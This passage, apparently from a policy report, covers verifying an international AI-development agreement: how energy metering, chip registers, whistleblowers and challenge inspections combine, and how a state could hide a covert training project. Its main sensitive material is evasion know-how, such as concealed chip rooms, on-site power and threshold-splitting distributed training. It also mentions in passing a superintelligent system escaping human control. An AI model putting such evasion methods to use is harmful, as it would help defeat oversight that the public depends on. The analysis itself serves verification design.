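Audits provide the best evidence about declared sites but don't help find undeclared ones. To find those, the verifier depends on outside monitoring and the chip register. A large country could weaken the monitoring by generating a site's electricity on the premises, and the register by keeping inspectors out of its chip factories.

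Wasil and colleagues drew up a similar table for individual methods, matching each weakness with other methods that might make up for it. If a country disguises a data centre's electricity use, customs records may show chips arriving in the same area. Customs records don't cover chips made at home, but factory inspectors can compare a plant's capacity with its declared output. However, some of the matched methods share a weakness. Wasil and colleagues recommend energy monitoring for finding data centres that satellites miss, but an operator could evade both by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

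### Counting, metering and auditing the same chips

At a declared site, the verifier can compare three measurements that should agree. Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors check these accounts with measurements, surveillance and visits to confirm each facility's layout. For a data centre, the account is:

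chip-hours available = chip-hours explained by audited work + idle chip-hours

Inspectors count the chips, auditors confirm the work, and power meters show how much of the remaining time the chips were idle. The earlier site with 100,000 H100s had 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days, and its declared work accounted for 125 million of them. Suppose the operator says the chips were idle for the other 91 million. At their rated power, the servers would have used 159 million kilowatt-hours for the declared work, plus a smaller amount while idle. If the chips had worked the whole time, the servers would have used 275 million kilowatt-hours, so a meter reading close to that would contradict the operator's claim.

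A second power cable could lower the power reading but not the heat, and a job invented to explain the 91 million chip-hours would probably fail a random rerun. The operator could instead leave 42,000 chips out of the declaration and put them in a concealed room. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the building's design during construction to rule this out, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities. To keep the account consistent, the operator would usually have to falsify at least two measurements that depend on different equipment.

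Agreement between the three figures shows only that any hidden work is smaller than the measurement error. In the most favourable case Kimpson and colleagues calculated, an energy total could still miss hidden work equal to 5.9% of a chip's capacity. Inspectors should also ask whether the declared work makes sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

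### Six layers and Swiss cheese

Baker and colleagues group the checks by where the evidence comes from. They call each group a layer, a set of similar methods that could verify all four claims without the other layers. A regime with three complete layers would check each claim three times.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs and signed reports from the AI chips | The verifier may not trust the chip maker |
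| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and recomputation | Power readings and reruns of declared work | Imprecise, and open to forged workloads |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who decide to report a violation | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Staff who give something away | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked computers | Other states find it hard to check |

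Baker and colleagues list satellite images as one of 15 supplementary methods, not as a layer of the scheme. The others include financial audits, security cameras and inspections of suspect sites. They call a method supplementary if it cannot establish any of the four claims, or if a cheat could clearly get around it even when the verifier uses it well. Satellite images can help show that a party has no large undeclared sites, but they may miss an underwater data centre or a project spread over many small buildings. They are still useful because hiding from them creates other risks for the cheat. To build an underwater site, for instance, the cheat may need to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and that company's staff could talk.

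Wasil and colleagues compare a verification regime to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each method has gaps, but a combination of methods can still catch a violation if their gaps are in different places. On this view, no method has to be complete, and satellite images are as suitable as any other method.

The layers would give more assurance if they existed. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the three technical layers until much more research and development is done, so a regime that started soon would have to rely on incomplete methods. The Swiss cheese comparison fits that situation better, but it can encourage false confidence, because adding layers does not help much if they all have the same weakness.

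### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Three of the six layers depend on people, because a large secret project is hard to run without many people knowing about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the paper on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the paper on Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who built and maintained the data centres or worked for suppliers.

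The number of people matters a great deal. As an illustration, suppose each participant has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, regardless of what the others do:

300 participants: 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

50 participants: 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

A government would therefore keep the group small, choose loyal people and tell each of them as little as possible. AI systems may help keep the group small by taking over more of the research, though Baker and colleagues think the government would probably still need some managers and maintenance staff. They also mention the idea of training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating government could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would be additional potential witnesses.

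Potential whistleblowers also need a safe way to report. Encrypted messages offer little protection if the state has cameras in the office or has tampered with the employee's computer. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected party regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building secured by the verifier. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something.

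During the visit, employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. They might expose a violation they hadn't known about, for example by noticing that the declaration describes a month-long job on their cluster that never took place. The party might leave the employees who know most off the list. To detect this, the verifier could look at publication records, check whether the number of staff is plausible, and ask the visitors whether anyone is missing.

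Governments could also reward people who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Rewards could attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty that protects whistleblowers, and it notes that people working on a secret project may also report it because they are afraid of what they are building.

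Interviews can reveal violations that nobody intended to report. Inspectors could question employees separately and look for contradictions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. It rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, before most technical methods could be ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff at AI companies and data centres. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

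Intelligence agencies can operate without the inspected party's consent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that they first identify the people and organisations most likely to take part in forbidden research, then look for traces of hiring or chip rentals in financial data. Agents could also pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join it or chip owners willing to rent to it. Such operations might also make real recruitment harder, because researchers could not be sure that an offer was genuine.

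Some of the specialists a cheat would need are few enough to approach individually. For example, defeating the chips' security features might require experts in attacking hardware. An academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and said that the few groups that were very good at attacks knew each other.

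National intelligence agencies have experience that an international body would lack, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing. Smaller states might rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But intelligence can fail badly, as when Western agencies missed the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s. Wasil and colleagues add that secret sources are a poor basis for discussion between governments. An agency that is certain a site exists may still be unable to reveal its evidence.

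### How detection chances combine

Nobody has measured how likely each check is to find a hidden site, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that, within a year, satellites would find a particular site with a probability of 0.5, grid data with 0.4 and human sources with 0.6. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 1 − 0.12 = 88%

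The checks are unlikely to be independent, because a government that hides a site well from one of them will probably hide it well from the others. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless and half are careful:

| Project | Satellites | Grid data | Human sources | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 99.9% |
| Careful | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 36% |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 68% |

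Each check succeeds as often as before on average, but together they now find only 68% of the projects. A government that has planned its violation for years would belong in the careful group, so the chance of catching it would be below 68%. A verifier would gain more from a check that fails for different reasons, such as random inspections of registered chips, than from another satellite.

The combined figure also covers only one kind of violation, and a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. If a regime would detect an undeclared site 88% of the time but hidden work at a declared site only 60% of the time, its effective detection rate is about 60%.

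Baker and colleagues note that this rule is approximate, because the route with the lowest risk of detection may be too expensive. A cheater may also misjudge which route that is.

Whether a 60% chance of detection is enough depends on the penalty. In the simplest model, a government gains G if it gets away with a violation and loses P if it is caught. With a detection chance of p, it is better off complying if:

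p × P > (1 − p) × G

If a government that cheats has a 60% chance of being penalised, the penalty has to exceed two thirds of the gain from cheating to deter it. At 36%, the penalty has to be about 1.8 times the gain. If a government believes that a secret AI programme would give it a decisive military advantage, there may be no realistic penalty large enough.

### What one flag is worth

A check that finds more hidden sites usually raises more false alarms as well. Suppose a verifier screens 2,000 large industrial sites, one of which conceals a data centre. The check would flag the data centre with a probability of 50%, and it wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sites:

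1,999 × 0.01 ≈ 20 false leads

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 20) ≈ 2.4%

A flagged site therefore has only about one chance in forty of being the data centre, and the chance is lower if the country may not have a hidden site. These numbers are illustrative too, but a 1% false-alarm rate is not especially high. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of recordings that contained no training, even with direct access to the chips' sensors.

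A second screening method could reduce the number of false leads. If it also had a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first method's, an average of only 0.2 innocent sites would be flagged by both. But if the second method detected real sites 40% of the time, both would flag the real one in only 20% of cases. To achieve the 88% in the earlier example, the verifier would instead have to follow up every flag from any of three methods, which would produce about 60 false leads if each had a 1% false-alarm rate.

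The verifier can avoid much of this trade-off by working in stages. After narrowing 2,000 sites to about 20, it can spend far more time and money on each one, using sharper images, thermal passes or an informant at the local utility. Suppose that at this stage it recognises a real data centre 90% of the time and clears 95% of the innocent sites. One false lead would remain on average, and the overall chance of finding the real site would be 45%, slightly below the 50% of the first screening. The verifier can also keep a record of the sites it has cleared, so that it does not investigate the same unusual factory again next year.

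### From the first signal to an inspection

A verifier should check a suspicious finding against a second source that would not be wrong for the same reason. For example, if a satellite image shows six new cooling towers at an old steelworks, they may serve a hidden data centre or a new furnace. Electricity records, steel shipments or a gap in the chip register would help the verifier work out which, more than another image of the towers would.

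If the second source supports the suspicion, the verifier can ask for an explanation. The site may turn out to be a cryptocurrency mine or a classified government network. Baker and colleagues mention studies of arms control that found permanent consultative commissions helpful at this stage. Experts from the parties meet regularly in these commissions and can settle misunderstandings before they become public accusations.

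Finding one hidden data centre proves a violation, but even an honest party cannot prove that it has none. Opening a steelworks to inspectors can resolve suspicions about that site, but it cannot rule out a data centre elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges of the field.

The request also alerts a guilty operator, who may then try to remove the servers. The 12,500 servers in the 100,000-chip example weigh more than 1,600 tonnes and would fill about 80 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each. The verifier should therefore arrange frequent satellite passes before making the request, to have a chance of seeing the lorries. A site with 157 racks of Rubin chips would be easier to clear, although its power connection and cooling pipes would remain.

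If the answer is unconvincing, the verifier needs to see the site. The draft treaty describes challenge inspections as a critical function of the agreement. A party can demand one at short notice when it suspects a violation. Such inspections already exist for chemical weapons. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres. That is a useful model for cases where an informant knows only which district a site is in. The host country still has to let the inspectors in, and Wasil and colleagues warn that it could hide evidence before it does. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

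The verifier has to complete all these steps quickly. Suppose it notices the site 30 days after training begins, spends 10 days finding a second source, allows 14 days for an answer and sends inspectors a week later. By the time they arrived on day 61, the operator would have finished two thirds of a 90-day training run. If the verifier had noticed the towers during construction, it could have completed the same steps before the operator switched on the first chip.

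### When the evidence remains unclear

Investigations will often end without a clear answer. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. The verifier could start with a focused investigation, using its ordinary methods more intensively on the suspect company or site. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear facility repeat its physical inventory. Repeating the inventory is slow and costly, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.

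If that fails, the verifier could ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. Tests in a trusted cluster might release more information than a "pass" or "fail", and eventually inspectors might read the code. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the party switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. The pause would be expensive for an innocent party and would not stop training at an undeclared site.

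The other parties could also impose part of a penalty without waiting for proof. Otherwise, a government could commit a series of small violations, each with a plausible excuse, that together amounted to a large one. The penalty should fall on whoever is responsible, and that may be a company acting without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations by their customers or companies. A government that reported a violation would be less likely to have been involved than one that did not report it.

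More intrusive investigations can damage the agreement they are meant to protect. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, argues that solving one verification problem in AI can make another worse. Better analysis of monitoring data makes violations easier to detect, but it also reveals more about a rival's legitimate work. If the parties limit access to protect their secrets, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. The parties could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what evidence justifies each more intrusive step.

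### Estimates for a real covert project

The most detailed published estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China regulating AI together. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help trace the rest. The 1.5% they could not locate would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, or three times as many as in the 100,000-chip example.

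The forecasters calculate that a secret project with these chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is an estimate of how long the project could go undetected before it gained that advantage, and the verifier might find it much sooner or never. The forecasters think a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be detected eventually, and they would be more confident if lie detectors and confidential audits improved.

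These estimates depend on favourable assumptions. The scenario deliberately has the American government make only good decisions, and the monitoring technology still needs one to two years of development. The estimate of a decade also assumes that the secret project cannot make up for its lack of chips with better training methods, whether its own or copied. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to calling the plan "trustless". Each side would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes.

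MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* similarly concludes that its proposed methods together make it "highly unlikely" that a training operation spread over many sites could stay secret. This is a judgement, since nobody has yet used the methods together against a real opponent.

Chip smuggling offers some evidence of how hard diversion is to detect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000 of these. If the central estimate is right, more than half of the smuggled computing capacity left no public evidence, though intelligence agencies may know about some of it. That capacity would be enough for three secret sites like the one in the example. An agreement would give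 the verifier a chip register and inspectors, which should make diversion easier to detect, but a government would probably hide its chips more carefully than most smugglers do.

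## Violations too small or too scattered to detect

The checks described so far all work best against large projects, but a dangerous project needs less computing hardware each year as training methods and chips improve. A violator may also divide the work among many sites, use chips that disappeared before the agreement began, or do research that needs no large training run. These problems weaken energy monitoring, audits and chip tracking at the same time, so adding another check of the same kind would not help much.

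### How fast the example shrinks

Suppose that developers reach a given capability with *a* times less computing each year, that new chips are *h* times as fast as last year's, and that they perform *e* times as many operations for the same energy. After *t* years, a 90-day run that reaches the same capability needs:

operations: C(t) = C₀ ÷ aᵗ

chips: N(t) = N₀ ÷ (a × h)ᵗ

megawatts: P(t) = P₀ ÷ (a × e)ᵗ

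The 100,000-chip example starts at 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations and 175 to 200 megawatts. Nvidia's Rubin chip, about four years newer than the H100, is 8.8 times as fast and needs a fifth to a seventh of the power for the same work. That makes *h* about 1.7 and *e* about 1.5.

Estimates of *a* differ widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6 when data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60, which would halve the computing needed every two months.

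The table applies these rates, and a moderate one of 3, to a cheat who has to keep using H100s. The last two columns show how long it takes until the run fits on 5,000 H100s and on 16. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide 5,000, and 16 is the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered.

| Yearly gain (*a*) | H100s after 3 years | Facility power after 3 years | Years until 5,000 are enough | Years until 16 are enough |
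|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 24,000 | 43–49 MW | 6.4 | 19 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 6.5–7.4 MW | 2.7 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2 MW | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 60 | Less than 1 | Under 1 kW | 0.7 | 2.1 |

A cheat with access to the newest chips would do much better. Even at the slowest rate, about 560 chips drawing 2 to 3 megawatts would be enough after three years, and Clymer's satellite classifier missed every data centre below 10 megawatts.

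The estimates differ partly because MIRI's includes gains from better data, which Gundlach's leaves out. MIRI's tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least computing, whether the savings came from better data or better methods. The gains from data can be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 44, or about 1.9 a year.

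The evidence for the fast rates is weak. Researchers often have only a handful of models to compare at each level of capability, and developers can train a model to do well on the tests that measure it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports reductions of 2 to 400 times a year from direct comparisons, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable. On the other hand, most estimates miss improvements in the later stages of training, which have been important recently.

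A small hidden project may also gain less from algorithmic progress than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 in tiny runs and 26 in runs 30 times larger.

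The right rate depends on the cheating party's goal. The faster estimates are more relevant if it wants to match an existing model, because it can copy published methods and data. A party that wants to overtake everyone has to discover new methods itself, probably with fewer chips and researchers than the open industry had.

### What OpenAI's loss data leave out

In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for its models from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

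The computing needed for a given capability may not be falling seven times as fast. The published graph shows when OpenAI released each model, but not how much computing went into it, and a company can lower its loss by using more computing. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power within a few months. If so, part of the acceleration was a delayed increase in computing. The measurement is also somewhat uncertain because the sample of code was small. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this.

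To calculate *a*, an analyst would need to know how much computing each model used and how much the older methods would have needed to match it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ for the same result, so the gain is about threefold. If the company had kept its training runs at the 2025 size, the new methods might have reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 2.5. The smaller figure is more relevant to a cheat with a fixed supply of chips.

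Loss also doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) lists science and programming among the skills that models learn in this stage. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, but loss barely changed between them, so a verifier who relied on loss would have missed most of that progress.

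### Training spread over many sites

Training normally needs fast links between chips because they all combine their corrections to the model after every step. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the results. Later versions exchange the parameters in portions while the chips keep training, and round each number to 4 bits. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, these measures together cut the required bandwidth by a factor of 100.

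A trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in 67 minutes, and a connection of 25 gigabits per second can do it in less than three minutes.

Demonstrations have grown quickly. INTELLECT-1, the internet project that synchronised its machines every 38 minutes, trained a model with 10 billion parameters. In June 2025, Clark (2025) described DiLoCoX in *Import AI 418*. Its developers partially trained a model with 107 billion parameters over links of one gigabit per second. They reported that DiLoCoX was 357 times as fast as the standard method over such links, with a negligible loss of quality, and believed the model was the largest anyone had trained this way. It was still far smaller than the trillion-parameter model in the example. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could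 lose the ability to restrain AI, that frontier companies and smaller groups continued to publish new methods in 2026.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval above 10²², and lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. But 16 H100s running at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers perform 10²³ operations in 90 days, ten times the level that requires approval. Ten such clusters could together reach the 10²⁴ limit in the same time. The ten would cost about $5 million in total at 2025 prices, and each would draw about 20 kilowatts before cooling.

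The draft does forbid this, because it counts any hardware that works together over a network as one cluster. MIRI, whose researchers wrote the draft, acknowledges that the rule is hard to enforce. If inspectors found one of the clusters, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. Parshall points out that a seller also can't know how a buyer will connect the chips later.

Limiting memory as well as speed makes evasion more expensive. Each site normally has to hold a copy of the whole model, so a cheat prefers chips with plenty of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates that a memory cap of 1,280 gigabytes would shrink the largest model that fits on an unregistered cluster from 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. The cheat would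 need about five times as many clusters for a model of the same quality, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more, which might deter a company but probably not a government.

Barnett also suggests that internet providers look for the data transfers typical of distributed training, but warns that competent operators might disguise them. A model with 91 billion parameters takes up about 45 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A site that sent its copy once an hour would average about 100 megabits per second, which an ordinary office connection can carry.

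Scattering protects a small project much better than a large one. Suppose the verifier has a 0.1% chance per year of finding any particular cluster, independently of the others:

10 clusters: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

6,250 clusters: 1 − 0.999⁶²⁵⁰ ≈ 99.8%

The second line shows the full 100,000-chip example divided into clusters of 16. The operator would have to rent thousands of rooms and repair machines in all of them, and investigators who found one room could trace suppliers or staff who know about others. A scattered project of this size is unlikely to stay secret for long, but the number of clusters it needs falls as training methods improve.

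The clusters may belong to different operators. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish a run spread over several clusters from a decentralised one, in which members of a community contribute their own machines. They warn that both could make training harder to detect and shut down. A decentralised run may have no single organisation that a verifier could inspect or a government could order to stop.

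### Chips from before the agreement

Even a perfect chain of custody for new chips would leave out those that factories sold earlier. A verifier can estimate the missing stock by subtraction:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed

Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million leading AI chips, and the 100,000-chip site in the example would use about 0.5% of them. The inventory would therefore have to be accurate to within 0.5% to rule out a single such site, and old sales records may not be that accurate.

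The two published estimates of unaccounted chips are both larger than that. The AI Futures Project's figure is roughly 300,000. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers took about 360,000 H100-equivalents to China without leaving public evidence. If all those smuggled chips ran for a year at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 14 times as many as the secret run in the example.

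That is an upper limit on the threat from chips smuggled into China. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, and the Chinese government could find and declare them if it wanted to. The chips become a threat if it declares only some of them, because other countries have no sales records to check the declaration against.

Barnett thinks the unaccounted stock could grow before an agreement begins. A government that expects a ban might stockpile chips, and many governments would refuse to open military data centres to foreign inspectors. Smaller countries are also acquiring chips quickly, although most chips are still in American data centres. The verifier should track the number of missing chips rather than their share of the total, because a country that can account for 98% of its chips may still have more hidden chips each year if its stock is growing rapidly.

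The draft agreement would find existing chips through mandatory reporting, sales records, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Barnett recommends that governments start searching now, before there is an agreement, and limit small buyers' direct purchases. Those customers could rent computing power over the internet instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres that are easier to track. However, small companies and laboratories would have less control over their data and depend on large cloud providers.

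### Progress without a large training run

Some violations would remain hidden even if the verifier knew the location of every large cluster. The largest models in Patel and Han's experiments took 10¹⁹ operations each, a thousandth of the level at which the draft agreement requires approval. One H100 can perform that many in about three and a half hours at 40% utilisation. A secret laboratory could use experiments of this size to look for better training methods and keep them for a later run. But it would not know whether the methods worked at full scale, and Patel and Han think that better data may help large models less than small ones.

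A developer can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from and took 3% of the computing. If the same ratio applied to the 100,000-chip example, a copy would need about 3,000 H100s for 90 days. Large modern models may not compress as well. Distillation also requires an existing model to learn from, so it helps a cheating developer catch up with permitted models more than overtake them.

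A model may become more capable without any new pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that the later stages of training could turn existing models into AI researchers better than any human. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each problem. This takes more computing per answer, but the price of a given level of performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that, for openly available models, this price falls roughly fourfold a year, with factors of about 3 from software and 1.3 from hardware.

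If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training cannot stop anyone from running it, so the verifier would have to monitor inference as well, including on small clusters. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training, but that a cluster of a few chips can run it. The parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove that all of them have been deleted.

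Running such a model in secret could also take very few people. In the earlier illustration, a project with 50 participants had a 22% chance of being reported within a year. If AI systems did nearly all the research and only ten people knew about it, the chance would fall to 5%. Interviews and intelligence would become less useful for the same reason. A verifier could therefore lose its best defences against projects too small for satellites and power meters to detect.

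### Replies and their price

Governments could respond by lowering the thresholds, limiting the supply of chips, restricting research, or using the delay to prepare for violations they cannot prevent.

| Reply | What it limits | Who bears the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lower thresholds | Small and scattered training runs | Universities, small companies and eventually private owners |
| Limits on chip production | More and faster chips | Chip makers, their suppliers and customers |
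| Rules on research | Better training methods | Researchers, their employers and users of AI |
| Preparing defences | The harm from a violation | Very few people |

The most direct response is to lower the thresholds, but they would have to keep falling as training methods improved. If *a* is 10, a run of 10²² operations will achieve in two years what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft agreement's ban is already strict, since the openly available models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took four and five times as much computing as it would allow. Baker and colleagues restricted their scheme to thousands of chips partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities, and each cut in the thresholds would give up some of that protection. MIRI's *Summary* says most consumer graphics chips are too weak to need monitoring for now, but states will have to revise what counts as AI hardware as algorithms improve.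 Barnett thinks controls on computing would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

Limits on chip production would intrude on far fewer people, because only a few factories make advanced chips. The parties could send all new chips to monitored data centres, or stop making faster ones. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, a cheat with today's H100s would still need 43 to 49 megawatts after three years, compared with 2 to 3 megawatts with the newest chips, so a freeze on faster chips would let satellites detect the hidden site for several more years. If *a* is 10, a cheat with H100s would need only 0.2 megawatts after three years, and a freeze would make little difference. A freeze would also be expensive for everyone who uses AI for permitted work. MIRI's summary suggests a milder version, in which factories make chips that can run models but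 not train them, although nobody yet makes chips designed to resist conversion to training.

Rules on research would address the main cause by reducing *a*. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some of these rules to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft agreement would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, which could include work on better methods for distributed training. Without such a ban, developers could keep improving their methods while training was limited. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal the unused methods, or that a company could break the rules and apply them all at once.

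Enforcing such rules means monitoring people and ideas. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which may be feasible while only a small group can advance the frontier. Some researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may keep classified research programmes closed to inspectors. If AI systems do the research, the verifier also has to find out what people ask them to do, which could mean screening ordinary customers' conversations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* admits that its proposals could leak sensitive information and create openings for authoritarian rule. Restricting research is the most intrusive of the four replies, but also the only one that could keep the other limits useful for decades.

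Preparing defences requires the least surveillance. While the limits hold, governments could fix vulnerable software and improve their protection against biological attacks, and researchers could work on controlling advanced AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use time in a similar way. According to Kaplan, they would agree not to cross a given limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

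The time defenders have depends on *a*. If a state can hide 5,000 H100s, they have more than six years at the slowest rate in the table, about 16 months if *a* is 10, and less than nine months at the fastest rate. Better security could reduce the harm from a hidden model that criminals or soldiers misuse, but it offers much less protection against a superintelligent system that escapes human control. The draft agreement would therefore prevent anyone from building such a system until researchers know how to make it safe.

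## Setting up the regime: inspectors, readiness and consent

How much time a limit gains also depends on how soon anyone can check compliance. A government could begin some checks immediately, but others still need trials on real hardware, and controls built into chips are years away. The parties would have to agree on who inspects, how often, and what the inspectors may see. Disputes over such questions have blocked arms-control agreements.

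### What could start now and what has to wait

Satellite monitoring and intelligence work can begin without an agreement. Inspections, chip counts and interviews need a signed one but no new technology.

| Starting point | Checks | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | Satellites, intelligence, inspections, chip counts, interviews, whistleblower programmes | Up to a year |
| Pilots | Protected power meters, network taps, random reruns, AI auditors | One to two years |
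| New chips | Built-in licences and trustworthy counters | Five and a half to eight years |

The first estimate, for interviews and whistleblower programmes, comes from Scher and Thiergart, and the second, for monitoring technology, comes from the AI Futures Project. The last is the sum of Aarne and colleagues' estimates for developing the chips and getting enough of them into use.

The second estimate looks optimistic for such a small field. IFP considers none of the technical methods mature and estimates that, even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on them. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium led by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI. The consortium would decide what needs verifying and by when, fund research, and give researchers access to hardware. Few researchers can afford their own, since one current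 AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal test cluster tens of millions.

IFP also wants teams to sign mock agreements and try to break them without getting caught. Each team, perhaps from a company or a national AI institute, would run real AI work on a cluster of less than a megawatt, enough for several hundred H100s. Prizes would go to teams that succeeded or proved that another team had cheated. The next step would be to build a complete verifiable data centre and have intelligence agencies try to defeat its verification.

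A related project, a data centre built to protect AI models from theft by foreign states, gives an idea of the price. RAND estimates, cited by IFP, that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million and a larger version $277 million to $345 million. Even the larger version would cost only about 6% as much as the 100,000-chip example.

### Inspectors on site or chips switched off

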